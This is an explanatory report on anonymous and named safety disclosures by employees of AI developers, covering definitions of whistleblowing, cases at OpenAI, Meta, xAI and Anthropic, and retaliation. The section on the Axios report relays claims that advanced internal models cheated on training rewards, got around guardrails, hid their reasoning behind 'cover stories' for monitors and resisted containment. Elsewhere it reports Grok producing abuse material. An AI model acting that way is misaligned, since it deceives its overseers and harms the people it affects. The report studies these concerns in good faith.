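# Anonymous disclosure of safety concerns by employees of AI developers

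## What counts as an anonymous disclosure, and why do AI employees make them?

An anonymous disclosure is a report of wrongdoing or danger by a person who withholds their name. Staff at companies that build advanced AI systems, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, can see what almost nobody outside can, including how a new model behaved in testing, which safeguards failed and what managers decided to do about it. A discloser is a current or former worker who reveals a safety failure or danger at an AI developer. Many disclosers withhold their names because they fear retaliation, such as dismissal, lost equity, a lawsuit or blacklisting.

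### What whistleblowing is

Disclosure of this kind is a form of whistleblowing, a word that scholars define in different ways. Jubb (1999), in *Whistleblowing*, argued for a deliberately narrow definition with six necessary elements. Delmas (2015), in *The Ethics of Government Whistleblowing*, lists them:

- an act: someone intentionally releases information;
- an actor: that person has, or once had, privileged access to an organisation's information;
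- a subject: the information concerns some wrongdoing that somebody is deliberately keeping from others;
- a target: the organisation;
- a recipient: an outside body that could put the wrong right;
- an outcome: the information enters the public domain.

None of the six items on Jubb's list requires the actor to give a name. An engineer who mails test logs to a newspaper with no return address can satisfy all six once the newspaper prints them. Jubb's actor must have had privileged access, and a recipient who does not know who the actor is has to judge that from the material alone. This affects the subject of the disclosure, because precise information is easier to believe but also easier to trace to the few people who had it. The act, the target and the outcome are the same with or without a name.

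Jubb treats whistleblowing as a public accusation, an act of dissent that requires disloyalty to the organisation, which might still seem to exclude people who don't give their names. As Delmas explains his view, whistleblowers take a stand, which puts them closer to dissidents than to informers who trade an accusation for a shorter sentence. Delmas doubts that accusation separates whistleblowers from informers, since some informers accuse out of civic duty, but she agrees that dissent is essential. But an employee can use a test log to accuse a company without giving a name. Jubb's definition leaves open whether that employee has a moral duty to tell the public who they are.

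Jubb's definition also excludes disclosures that stay inside the organisation or never become public, which matters more in practice. A researcher who writes to her own company's board does not count as a whistleblower, and neither does one whose tip a regulator acts on without making it public. *Whistleblowing: The Advantages of Self-Regulation*, a working paper from the University of Waikato, compares Jubb's definition with a broader one that Near and Miceli published in 1996. Theirs covers any current or former member of an organisation who discloses illegal, immoral or illegitimate practices to someone who may be able to act, so it includes both researchers.

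The broader definition also fits how whistleblowers behave. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) covers 30 well-known whistleblowers from 1978 to 2020, in industries from energy to intelligence. Half of them made their first report to someone inside the organisation, and at least 83% made their last report to someone outside it. A definition limited to external disclosures would therefore leave out the first report in half of these cases.

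### Who knows the name, and who hears the report

People use "anonymous" loosely for almost any unnamed source. The International Organization for Standardization's guideline *Whistleblowing management systems* (2021) classifies disclosures by what the recipient knows about the source.

In a named disclosure, which ISO calls "open", the discloser does not hide their identity. In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, and seven of them signed it with their names. In a confidential disclosure, the recipient knows the discloser's name and promises to protect it. Thomas Tamm, a lawyer at the US Justice Department, told New York Times reporters about a secret wiretapping programme, and they did not reveal his identity. In an anonymous disclosure, the recipient does not know who the discloser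 is. The source of the Panama Papers, a leak of files about offshore companies, hid their identity from the journalists who received it.

Beri and Baker count Tamm and the Panama Papers source among the four people in their sample of 30 who sought anonymity. Grouping them is reasonable for some purposes, since the public knew neither name, but Tamm's secret depended on other people's willingness to keep it, while the Panama Papers source only had to avoid their own mistakes. The four cases make up 13% of the sample, which is weak evidence of how common unnamed disclosure is, because Beri and Baker drew their cases from public lists of notable whistleblowers. They point out that a person nobody can name is less likely to become notable.

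Most "anonymous sources" in news reports are, like Tamm, known to the journalists. Buttry writes in *Confidential sources*, a guide to journalism ethics, that few if any news stories rely on people whose identities the journalists do not know. At the Associated Press, the reporter's manager must also know the source's identity, according to News Literacy Matters. A truly anonymous source is a caller who refuses to give a name or someone who emails from an untraceable account. Buttry advises reporters to treat what such a source offers as a lead and then find sources they can trust. Potter, in *Everything-but-the-kitchen-sink*, describes a rare exception, the unmarked package of Donald Trump's tax records that arrived at the New York Times.

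When an article quotes an AI company employee "who asked not to be named", at least one person outside the company, and often two, could name that employee. This helps the reader because the reporter can ask how the employee knows and check that the job is real. But it also puts the employee at risk of being identified. Buttry tells reporters to consider, before promising anonymity, whether seized phone records would lead to the source.

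Disclosures also differ by who receives them. An employee can use an internal channel, such as a manager, a hotline or the board, or an external one, such as a regulator, a legislator or a journalist. A public disclosure makes the information available to everyone, directly or through the press. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, used both internal and external channels to report the Tuskegee experiment, in which the Service left Black men with syphilis untreated for decades in order to study them. Delmas recounts that Buxtun filed two official protests within the Service before he leaked the story to the Washington Star.

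The clearest example in AI of a channel for anonymous reports to a regulator is the European Commission's *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, which the Commission's AI Office runs to receive reports of breaches of the EU's AI Act. Officials can ask follow-up questions through a secure inbox without ever learning the person's name. Pingen (2026), in *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, notes that contractors, shareholders and board members can use it as well as employees.

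How to classify recipients is not quite settled. *Monitoring Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Nowers and Terracol, 2025), a guide from the anti-corruption group Transparency International, classes a report to a journalist or an elected official as public disclosure from the outset. That seems premature, since a legislator may keep the matter private and a journalist may never publish.

Workers can report to any of these recipients with or without giving their names, and the same disclosure can be anonymous to one person but not to another. A worker might give her name to a lawyer, who passes the tip to a regulator without it. The six unnamed signers of the 2024 letter were presumably known to whoever collected the signatures.

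### Why outsiders depend on insiders

At least 27 of Beri and Baker's 30 whistleblowers worked for the organisation they reported. This high share is partly due to the sampling, because people who compile lists of whistleblowers tend to have insiders in mind. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which takes tips from anyone, found that only 62% of its whistleblowers were insiders. Outsiders can detect some financial fraud from reported figures. Harry Markopolos never worked for Bernard Madoff, but he could see that the returns Madoff reported made no sense.

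Safety work at an AI developer leaves far fewer traces of that sort. Outsiders can test a released model for dangerous behaviour, and many do, but they cannot see how the company tested it beforehand. Some developers give outside evaluators early access, but most outsiders cannot examine a model before its release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, warns that the public can judge outside evaluators' tests only if it knows how much time and access the evaluators had, whether the developer paid them, and what they were free to reveal.

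Nearly everything else the public knows about safety practices comes from the companies themselves. Bommasani and colleagues make this point, citing a 2024 index that graded 14 major developers on how much they published. The average score was 47% for information about risks and 31% for information about the measures taken against them. California and the EU have since required large developers to report more. But readers of a safety report still see only what the company wrote, and only someone who was there can check it against what happened inside the company.

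*Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, a law article, identifies intellectual property protection as the most important barrier to holding companies to account for their algorithms, because it often keeps crucial information hidden. The article also says that whistleblowing works especially well where one side holds most of the information. In *My Perspective on "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence"*, Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who signed the "Right to Warn" letter by name, distinguishes information that would help a competitor copy a system from other confidential material, such as internal discussions or details of safety systems that give the company no competitive edge. Under this distinction, an employee could reveal that a safeguard failed without revealing how to build the model.

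Unlike accounting fraud, the conduct that alarms an AI researcher may not be illegal. Bommasani and colleagues give the example of a company that releases a model without following its own published safety policy, which may clearly pose a risk without violating any existing law. The signers of the 2024 letter similarly objected that whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. ISO's guideline defines wrongdoing more broadly than most statutes do. It includes any act or omission that can cause harm, now or in the future, such as a breach of the organisation's own policies or a risk to public safety.

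Employees withhold their names partly because they fear retaliation, but there are other reasons. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025), a paper on outside checks of whether developers keep their safety commitments, describes several pressures that lead staff to censor themselves even when a reviewer asks them directly. They may worry about breaching a confidentiality agreement or about their own legal position. They may also be reluctant to hold up a release that would raise the company's value, since the delay would cost them and their colleagues money. The paper's remedies include anonymous reporting systems and surveys.

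The signatures on the 2024 letter are consistent with that. Four of the five signers who worked at an AI company at the time withheld their names, compared with two of the eight who had already left. Thirteen people are too few to prove much, but one would expect this difference if people who could still lose their jobs were more cautious.

### The shortened-test case

An invented case illustrates these distinctions. An AI company plans to spend six weeks evaluating whether its new model could help someone make a biological weapon. With the release date close, the company runs the evaluation in five days and releases the model on schedule. Nine people know this, and one of them, a researcher, thinks the public should know too.

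In version A, the company writes in its published safety report that it completed the test as planned. That is false, and only the nine can say so.

In version B, the company has said nothing false and broken no law. It did not publish a schedule for the test or say how long the test took. Readers may well assume that the evaluation was thorough, but nobody at the company told them so.

Version A looks like an ordinary subject for whistleblowing, because the company is hiding a false statement. Version B is harder to judge. If the six weeks came from the company's own safety policy, then cutting them to five days is wrongdoing by ISO's standard. If they were only a line in a project plan, the researcher has to argue from the danger itself, and she could be wrong about it. The company might have put five times as many people on the job, or the early results might have been so clear that further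 weeks would have added nothing. ISO asks that a whistleblower have a reasonable belief, one that another person in the same circumstances would share, and in version B her eight colleagues may not share hers.

She does not need to reveal how the model works in either version. The length of a test is confidential, but under Saunders's distinction it is hardly a trade secret.

An anonymity set is the group of people who could have made a given disclosure, judging by what it reveals. If she reports that a six-week test took five days, her set is nine people, all of whom the company can question. If she says only that the biological testing was rushed, the set might grow to dozens, but a regulator or reporter would have little to check and the company could easily dismiss the claim. A promise of confidentiality does not remove the risk of being identified. Transparency International's *Open,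 confidential or anonymous reporting?* warns that the content of a report can reveal who made it, even when the organisation takes care to protect their identity.

The researcher therefore has to decide whether to disclose at all, given that in version B the company has broken no rule that binds it and she may be wrong about the danger. She also has to decide whom to tell, from a manager who could order the test run again to a journalist who could only report that it was cut short. Finally, she has to decide whether to use her own name. Anonymity might protect her, but going public might too. Beri and Baker observe that some whistleblowers identify themselves because an employer can then punish them only publicly.

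## What have anonymous AI employees revealed, and what followed?

Unnamed sources have told journalists about hurried safety tests at OpenAI, lax rules for children's chatbots at Meta and, in November 2026, unreleased models that their own developers struggle to control. The fullest list of such stories comes from the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), which puts insiders at AI companies in touch with lawyers. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers a selection of 30 anonymous cases from March 2025 to February 2026 and classes 16 of them as AI safety cases.

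AIWI calls a source anonymous if the press did not print a name, so most of the 16 are probably confidential disclosures.

AIWI also argues that anonymous reporting has become far more common than named whistleblowing, citing 16 unnamed cases from a single year and only six named ones from nearly a decade. The comparison is weaker than it looks because the ratio partly reflects which cases AIWI wrote up first. Its *Case Studies* describes these 22 as the cases published so far, out of more than 70 identified. Each case is also a news story rather than a person, so a story with one source counts the same as one with thirty.

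### How many of the 16 are safety disclosures by staff?

Some of AIWI's sources never worked for an AI developer, and some of the stories have little to do with safety. The table sorts all 16 on both points, using AIWI's own descriptions. In it, xAI is Elon Musk's AI company, Grok is its chatbot, and DOGE was the Trump administration's cost-cutting office.

| Story | Unnamed sources | Developer's staff? | About safety? |
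|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's shorter safety tests | Eight people familiar with the testing | Probably most | Yes |
| Meta's chatbot rules for children | One Meta employee | Yes | Yes |
| Sexual-abuse material and Grok (2025) | More than 30 xAI workers | Yes | Yes |
| Warnings to xAI's managers about sexual images (2026) | More than six former staff of X and xAI | Yes | Yes |
| Grok's altered instructions and antisemitic posts | xAI employees | Yes | Yes |
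| End of OpenAI's Mission Alignment team | OpenAI insiders | Yes | Partly |
| Departure of half of xAI's founders | Current and former staff | Yes | Partly |
| Sam Altman's honesty with OpenAI's board | Some of 250 interviewees | Some | Partly |
| Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon | Six people, including officials | Unclear | Partly |
| Benchmark scores of Meta's Llama 4 | Meta engineers | Yes | No: product quality |
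| OpenAI's caution about publishing economic research | Four people familiar with the matter | Unclear | No: research policy |
| OpenAI's search for leakers | One person familiar with the matter | Unclear | No: staff relations |
| OpenAI's subpoenas to critics | A few, alongside named people | Unclear | No: legal tactics |
| Delays to OpenAI's Stargate data centres | Three people involved | Unclear | No: finance |
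| xAI's Pentagon contract | A former Pentagon official | No | No: procurement |
| DOGE's use of Grok to monitor federal workers | Nearly 20 people who knew of DOGE's work | No | No: surveillance |

Only five of the 16 cases are clearly safety disclosures by people inside a developer. Four more touch on safety. The account of the founders' departure from xAI, for example, mentions worries about safety practices among complaints about 16-hour days. Another reader might classify a case or two differently, and someone who counts mass unemployment as an AI risk would include the economic research, but only a very broad definition of safety would cover all 16. In *Case Studies*, AIWI describes the set as cases about safety risks "and leadership", which is more accurate than its headline count.

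AIWI did not contact any of the companies. Its summary gives six cases for OpenAI and five for xAI, but its list contains seven for OpenAI and six for xAI. The list is most useful as an index to other people's reporting.

### OpenAI's shorter safety tests

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times published *OpenAI slashes AI model safety testing time*. According to a summary of the story, *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the paper that evaluators had recently had only days to assess new models and that the tests were less thorough than before. Evaluators had six months to test GPT-4 in 2023, according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The word "reckless" in that title came from a current tester.

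According to AIWI, testers said that some dangerous capabilities had been discovered only two months into the old six-month testing period. This strengthens the complaint, because even a company that had added testers would have to explain how a few days of testing could catch what once took two months to find. The sources also said that the versions OpenAI tested were earlier than the ones it released, a problem that extra staff would not fix.

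The evidence was testimony without a published document to support it, but eight people agreed on a claim that OpenAI could have refuted from its own records. Other outlets repeated the story the same day, including Semafor in *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025), but they relied on the same eight people and added no independent confirmation. AIWI reports that METR, an outside organisation that evaluates models for OpenAI, corroborated the account. That would be stronger evidence, although METR could speak only about its own tests.

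When a reporter asked OpenAI about the story the following week, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly revised Preparedness Framework, its policy for testing and managing severe risks. This response did not settle whether the tests had become shorter. AIWI credits the story with reshaping the debate over the framework, and the revision came out within days of the story. But a company is unlikely to rewrite such a policy in under a week, and the new version removed a test. Goldman and Kahn (2025) reported in *OpenAI updated its safety framework* that OpenAI would no longer check models before release for their ability to persuade or manipulate people. AIWI also says that the story prompted scrutiny in Congress, but does not say that the testers got any more time.

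### Meta's rules for children

By August 2025, according to AIWI, Reuters had obtained a 200-page set of Meta's internal chatbot rules from an unnamed employee. The rules let chatbots engage children "romantically or sensually". They also permitted racist hypotheticals and, with a disclaimer, false medical information. Meta's legal and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the rules.

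Meta confirmed that the document existed and revised it. After that, the employee's identity hardly affected the argument, because the rules existed in writing even if the employee was spiteful or had misunderstood how Meta applied them. A document that several departments have approved has probably had many readers, so its anonymity set may be far larger than the nine people in the shortened-test case.

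Meta's revision is the clearest effect of any story on AIWI's list, since the company changed the text that Reuters had exposed. AIWI adds that 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, the Senate opened an investigation and the Federal Trade Commission began an inquiry. The story may well have prompted all three, but AIWI does not show that the officials cited the document, and they had other reasons to worry about children and chatbots.

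### Sexual-abuse material at xAI

AIWI describes two sets of disclosures from xAI. In September 2025, Business Insider reported on interviews with more than 30 current and former workers who labelled data for the company. Workers described users asking Grok for child sexual abuse material, and said that Grok had produced it in some cases. One had quit over the volume of such requests. When AIWI later announced its case studies, it made the stronger claim that more than 30 workers had reported Grok producing the material. The case page makes the narrower claim, which is safer to rely on.

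The story also included a figure that did not depend on the workers' accounts. xAI filed no reports in 2024 with the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the US clearing house for such material, while other companies filed 67,000 reports related to AI. Zero reports could mean that xAI found the material and failed to report it, or that it never looked. Either would reflect badly on the company, and the workers' accounts help to show which happened.

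The Washington Post published the second story in February 2026. More than half a dozen former employees of xAI and of X, Musk's social network, supplied internal documents and said that safety teams had repeatedly warned managers that the companies' AI tools could enable abuse material. They also said that xAI's safety organisation had only two or three people for most of 2025. AIWI records no reply from xAI to either story.

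It is doubtful that anonymous disclosure led French police to raid xAI's offices, though AIWI lists the raid first among its consequences. The raid came days after the second story, but AIWI says the September story had already triggered a criminal investigation in France before the Post published anything. The September story may not have been the cause either, because Grok's sexualised fake images became a public scandal in December 2025, and prosecutors could see them without a source inside xAI.

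The same problem affects AIWI's account of Grok's antisemitic posts earlier in 2025. AIWI lists Turkey's decision to block Grok and the resignation of X's chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, as results of the story. But anyone could read the posts on X. Employees helped explain what had gone wrong inside the company, and Turkey probably didn't need that explanation to decide to block Grok.

### The Axios report on unreleased models

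The broadest disclosure so far came on 24 November 2026. *AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. The sources told Axios that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. The sources also said the models had become difficult and perhaps impossible to contain or control in internal tests.

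Mills's sources described two technical reasons. First, developers improve models through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating, sometimes by getting around safety guardrails. Second, developers have relied on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts, but the sources said the most advanced internal models have sometimes hidden that reasoning or written a "cover story" to satisfy whoever was monitoring them. One researcher expected that models smarter than people would succeed in tricking them, and that many existing safeguards would then stop working.

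Some of the sources thought the problems could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Staff also debated a middle course in which the companies would keep their strongest models for internal use. Some people favoured letting outsiders benefit through products for science, mathematics and business. Several employees accused executives of losing touch with how severe the risks were, and people with direct knowledge of the issue feared that executives would put profit before safety.

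OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that the company might slow down or hold models back even at a cost, and that it had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson also said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", which is a good objection to the middle course of keeping models internal. Mills notes that unreleased models were responsible for the hack of the AI company Hugging Face earlier in the year, so a model can do damage outside the company that built it even if it is never released.

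Neither reply denied the report, but the report contained little that a company could have denied, because it named no model and included no document or test result. Some of the sources worked outside the two companies, and Mills does not say how many. "Many employees" is the sources' own estimate, and people worried about safety are more likely to talk to a reporter about it. The claim about hidden reasoning is more concrete than the claims about staff opinion, since logs of the models' reasoning, which only the companies have, could support or refute it.

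Less than a week later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay announcing measures that included a delay to the pretraining of the company's next model (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). Publication of the Axios article can't have caused the delay, because the company's spokesperson had already mentioned a pretraining delay, apparently the same one, in that article. More likely, the worries that led staff to talk to Axios also reached Amodei directly.

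### What Coxon's and Robinson's names added

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 and explained why on X. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, points out that he considered their safety work inadequate to the pressure of the race between companies, but did not call it fake. He also thought that private companies should not decide alone whether to build such systems. He disclosed that executives and senior researchers who chose moderate words for the press were expressing fear in private, where outsiders could not observe it.

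Two people still employed at Anthropic then confirmed part of this under their own names. *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes both. Evan Hubinger, who leads the company's work on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), agreed that staff believed AI could kill everyone. He put the chance above 10% within a decade and added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote that more senior employees were generally more concerned. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026), Marks makes clear that he was speaking for himself. Hubinger also wrote that Anthropic was trying its best, a milder judgment than Coxon's charge of irresponsibility.

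VandeHei and Allen called these warnings impossible to validate. That is fair for the 10% figure, which is one man's estimate whether or not he signs it. The missing plan is different because Hubinger is the person one would expect to have such a plan, which readers can see only because they know his name and job. The same sentence would have been much weaker evidence if Axios had attributed it to "a person familiar with Anthropic's research".

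A name also lets other people question the speaker. The day after he resigned, Coxon told Axios that he had left Anthropic two months before any of his shares in it would vest, although he still held equity in OpenAI. *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) also reports that he admitted he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but feared that it would. Readers can take into account that this admission considerably narrows his accusation. The sources for the November report may have had shares, grudges or only second-hand knowledge, and readers cannot tell which.

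Coxon's posts had more than 115 million views by the time of that interview. *‘Gambling with our lives’* (Huamani, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders cited the admissions of "the very people building this technology" and promised a bill to pause AI development. Since Sanders referred to the insiders himself, the link between the disclosures and his promise is easier to accept than the one AIWI draws to the French raid, though he had called for regulation before. Amodei's decision to argue for slower progress is harder to attribute to the posts. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) made the case later that month, and Coxon may have affected the timing, but Amodei wrote that he had become convinced over the previous few months, partly because AI had advanced so fast since the summer. More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had also signed a letter in July asking for tools to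 slow automated AI development.

David Robinson worked at OpenAI for three and a half years and wrote the safety reports for 12 launches, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026). On 3 October he announced in The Atlantic that he had left. *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) quotes him as writing that his former colleagues were smart and tried to make good choices, but that the company was sprinting from one launch to the next without enough care. He wanted AI companies to copy nuclear power plants, where layers of backup stop one person's mistake from becoming a disaster.

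OpenAI's spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, replied that the company makes sure its models do not become more capable than it can safely manage, according to iHeart's *OpenAI Safety Worker Alleges Company's Culture Is Broken* (2026). OpenAI had shelved the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra that same week because the model had failed the company's own safety tests, not because of Robinson's essay.

Because Robinson used his name, he also faced questions about money. The Chinese technology site 爱范儿 reported in *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026) that one reader demanded that everyone who leaves an AI company on grounds of conscience disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. The request is reasonable, but the answer would not show whether Robinson was right about the company's culture.

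Unnamed staff supplied most of the checkable facts. Coxon and Robinson, who spoke under their own names, revealed nothing as specific as the Meta rules or the cut in testing from six months to a few days. Coxon described what colleagues believed, and Robinson cited a failure that OpenAI had already announced, in which its AI went rogue during testing. One likely reason is that people who sign a statement can be identified and may still owe the company confidentiality, so offering a judgement is safer for them than releasing a document.

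Anonymous employees also supplied most of the criticism of executives by current staff. One exception is Joshua Achiam, whom AIWI lists as a named dissenter over OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics in the autumn of 2025. He was working at OpenAI at the time and stayed until the following July, by which time he had become its chief futurist.

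## What retaliation do disclosers face, and how does it change where they report?

An AI developer can retaliate against a discloser by dismissing her, cancelling her shares, enforcing a contract against her or suing her. A foreign worker who is dismissed can also lose her visa, and other developers may decline to hire a discloser. Employees weigh these risks when they choose whether to report to a manager, a regulator or a journalist, so a threat can change where they report even if the company never carries it out.

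### The forms retaliation takes

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had fired three researchers, Jasmine Wang, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, for mishandling sensitive information. The Straits Times reported in *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026) that the alleged breach involved work with an outside organisation that evaluates AI, and that all three had posted regularly about AI safety in the preceding weeks. The three say OpenAI punished them for being outspoken (Huo, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). Both accounts could be partly true, since a company can enforce a genuine rule more strictly against its critics. To check this, an outsider would need to know how OpenAI treated other employees who broke the same rule.

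Employees can also lose their jobs over complaints they made only inside the company. Devin Kim joined xAI as an engineer in 2024, rose to a leadership position within months, and sued the company in June 2026. Claims Journal's *xAI Accused of Illegally Firing Engineer Who Raised Safety Concerns* (2026) reports his allegation that his supervisor, the co-founder Jimmy Ba, rejected the safety mechanisms he pressed for. He says Ba then fired him in September 2025, just before he was to present on AI safety to the company's leaders. This is only Kim's side of the dispute, and xAI did not immediately respond to the allegations.

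Dismissal from an AI developer is expensive for employees because much of their pay comes as shares that they earn, or "vest", over several years. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* points out that OpenAI employs most of its staff at will, so it can generally dismiss them without showing a good reason, and that those it dismisses could lose lucrative future payouts.

Contracts can restrict employees even after they leave. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to reveal the company's information, while a non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticise the company, even using only public information. Companies can enforce these agreements in court or in private arbitration. After Sarah Wynn-Williams, Facebook's former director of public policy, published a book about the company, Meta used an arbitration clause in her contract to bar her from promoting the book. Transformer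 describes her on stage in London in late 2025, keeping silent whenever the conversation came near Facebook. Her book was not an AI safety disclosure, but the same kind of clause would work against one.

Outside groups can also face legal threats. AIWI's founder, Karl Koch, told Transformer that an AI company he did not name sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for companies to publish details of their whistleblowing systems.

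Immigration trouble usually results from dismissal, because a foreign researcher whose visa depends on her employer may have to find another sponsor quickly or leave the country. Beri and Baker suggest that the United States could grant whistleblowers S visas, which it gives to foreigners who help with criminal investigations. Their proposal is mainly for people who report from abroad, for example on chip smuggling, but a visa that did not depend on an employer would also help someone already working in California.

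Blacklisting is the hardest form of retaliation to document, because a company need not explain why it didn't hire someone. Beri and Baker describe the AI industry as relatively tight-knit, citing former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who compared San Francisco to a college town where the same small circle works together during the week and socialises at weekends. A reputation for leaking could spread there without leaving a written record. Such a reputation doesn't end every career, though. Kim became president of the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, the week before Reuters reported his lawsuit.

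### OpenAI's exit agreements

The best-documented threat to AI employees was the loss of equity they had already earned. In May 2024 the Vox journalist Kelsey Piper reported that she had seen the agreement OpenAI gave to departing employees. It forbade them to criticise the company for the rest of their lives, or even to acknowledge that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and then broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity.

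Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher in OpenAI's governance division, refused to sign the agreement. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) puts the equity he risked at nearly $2 million. Because he refused, he could criticise OpenAI under his own name. Those who signed could not even explain why they were silent. According to Whistleblower Network News, unnamed sources told Vox that this was part of the reason so few employees would speak publicly.

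OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised within days. In a post quoted in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*, he wrote that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that the provision should never have been in its documents and that he had not known about it. Someone then leaked more documents to Vox. Gizmodo reported that Altman and other senior executives had signed papers containing the threat to equity, and that some departing employees had only a week to decide. Altman may have signed without reading closely, but the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the provision dated from 2019, according to Neowin's *OpenAI reportedly threatened ex-employees of their vested equity if they criticize publicly*.

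On 23 May, less than a week after Altman's apology, OpenAI changed its terms. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) sets out what it promised:

- It would not cancel vested equity, whether or not the former employee had signed.
- It released former employees from their non-disparagement agreements, except where the promise was mutual, meaning that the company had also agreed not to criticise them.
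- It would remove the language from the papers it gave to people leaving in future.

The confidentiality agreements remained a problem. The "Right to Warn" letter, which Kokotajlo helped to organise, appeared less than two weeks later and still objected to them. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* observed that the signers offered few details. Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the New York Times that day was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in its Bing search engine without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Readers could not tell whether he had little more to reveal or was unable to reveal more.

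How much a threat deters people depends on what they believe about it, and the exit agreement did not frighten everyone. In *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a collection of former employees' accounts, one person who signed recalls assuming that OpenAI could not possibly mean to sue people for saying something true and reasonable. Legal advice later suggested that the agreement was probably unenforceable. This person had also sold their OpenAI shares, and said it had never occurred to them that the company could claw back equity. But someone with $2 million at stake might well stay quiet rather than test a clause in court.

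### Why motive is hard to prove

OpenAI fired Ryan Beiermeister, its vice-president of product policy, in early January 2026. Sayidali and colleagues write that the dismissal came within weeks of her objecting to the launch of a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and raising concerns about child safety.

OpenAI gave her a different reason, that the dismissal was related to sexual discrimination against a male colleague, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, which carries the opening of a Wall Street Journal report. She called the allegation "absolutely false". Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* notes that the Journal relied on unnamed sources for its account of the timing. OpenAI said that she had made valuable contributions and that her departure was unrelated to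 the concerns she had raised.

Harm to a worker counts as retaliation only if it happened because of the disclosure, and timing alone can't establish that. If a colleague complains about a worker who has just objected to a product, a manager might use the complaint to get rid of a critic, or the complaint might be serious enough that the company has to act on it. The manager could also have both reasons and might not know which one was decisive. Internal messages and the treatment of similar complaints would help show the reason, but the company holds those records and may have to keep them private to protect the colleague.

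Sayidali and colleagues conclude that almost no one can prove the firing was retaliation, and that everyone still at the company will take it as a warning. They favour stronger protection, and Koch runs a group that campaigns on the issue, but the point holds even if OpenAI is telling the truth. Employees considering a report act on their estimate of the risk, without needing proof, and an ambiguous dismissal raises that estimate.

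Beiermeister also could not easily have objected anonymously, because an executive whose job includes judging product policy is identified when she speaks in a meeting. Senior safety staff often report concerns internally under their own names as part of their work, and may not realise until later that they have taken a risk.

### How often do whistleblowers suffer retaliation?

Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI developers retaliate against disclosers. The nearest substitute is Beri and Baker's set of 30 well-known cases from other industries, which they drew at random from lists compiled by Wikipedia and the Government Accountability Project, a whistleblower support group. They spent 90 minutes to three hours on each case, filling in 58 fields from interviews, news reports and academic work.

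There was evidence of retaliation in 17 of the 30 cases studied (57%), or 67% if it also happened in the three unclear cases. The ranges below also reflect missing information. Harassment was the most common form of retaliation (27–37%), followed by unjust dismissal (20–30%), and at least four people received death threats. Whistleblowing damaged careers in 43–57% of cases and helped them in 17–30%. Of the four people who sought anonymity, two later lost it.

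In this sample, 13% of whistleblowers sought anonymity, but a list of famous cases can greatly understate the true share. Suppose, hypothetically, that 1,000 people disclose wrongdoing under their own names and another 1,000 do so anonymously. If 3% of the named disclosers and 0.5% of the anonymous ones become famous, a list of famous cases will contain 30 named people and five anonymous ones. Anonymous disclosers would make up 14% of that list, even though they were half of all disclosers.

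The retaliation figure could be too high or too low. A dismissal or a death threat makes a better news story, so famous cases may overrepresent retaliation. But Beri and Baker also acknowledge that their sample includes only whistleblowers who got their information out. It omits anyone whose employer silenced them first and anyone who stayed silent after seeing what happened to a colleague.

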